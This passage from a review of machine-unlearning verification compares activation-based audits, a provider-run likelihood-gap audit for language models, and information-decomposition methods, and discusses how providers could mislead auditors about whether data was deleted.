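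The auditor then measures the same four changes for an equal number of retained pictures, since any update to a model may shift its activations somewhat. To set a threshold, the auditor shuffles the labels "deleted" and "retained" many times and records how large a difference chance alone would produce. The claim passes if the second largest of the four standardised differences exceeds this threshold, so one unusual measurement is not enough. For example, if the differences are 5.1, 3.8, 1.2 and 0.4 and the threshold is 2.5, the claim passes because 3.8 is above 2.5.

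This procedure was correct in 98.9% of cases for categories and 94.9% for individual pictures, and it rejected over 99% of the fakes. It would need changes to work for language models, where a fact has no fixed category and may appear in many texts. More fundamentally, changed activations do not prove that the information is gone. RMU changes activations on purpose, yet Reisizadeh and colleagues could still recover answers from them. Such a check might therefore accept an RMU model that still contains the knowledge.

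The auditor also has to trust that the environment reports the activations correctly and that the submitted model is the one that answers users. Zhou and colleagues' procedure does not cover these assumptions, so a provider could show the auditor an unlearned model and continue to run the original.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose an audit for language models that the provider carries out itself. It compares how probable the original and the unlearned model find the same answer:

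$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\Big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Suppose an answer $y$ has two tokens, and unlearning lowers their probabilities from 0.8 to 0.008 and from 0.5 to 0.05. The logarithms fall by 4.61 and 2.30, so their average, $G$, is about 3.45. $G$ should be large for deleted answers and close to zero for retained ones. Tiwary and colleagues count a model as auditable if $G$ separates the two groups well. They also tested whether eleven methods forget the target, retain other knowledge and avoid odd replies that would reveal a deletion request. None of the methods passed all four tests on TOFU's 10% split.

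The solution first trains the model until $G$ is at least 6 for deleted answers, which makes each token about 400 times less probable on average. It then uses the original model to write replies and discards any reply with a large $G$. On TOFU this improved the average score on all four tests, but on MUSE's news articles the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

This is strange evidence for deletion, because the original model still has the person's data in its weights and still writes the replies, while the unlearned model only helps filter them. The first stage also trains the model to score well on the statistic that the provider later presents as proof. Tiwary and colleagues warn against using their method for models with public weights, since an attacker might exploit the gap to extract the deleted data.

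An independent auditor would therefore need to test what information remains, as well as what has changed. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* tries to separate the two. It counts information about the forgotten data as removed if only the original model contains it, and as a remaining privacy risk if the original and unlearned models share it. An auditor with full access could also use the relearning test from *OpenUnlearning*, but that test requires a retrained reference model, which rarely exists for a large commercial system. Some verification methods avoid the need for a reference model by planting marked records before training and later testing for traces of them, but they can't help someone who learns only afterwards that a model has trained on her data.
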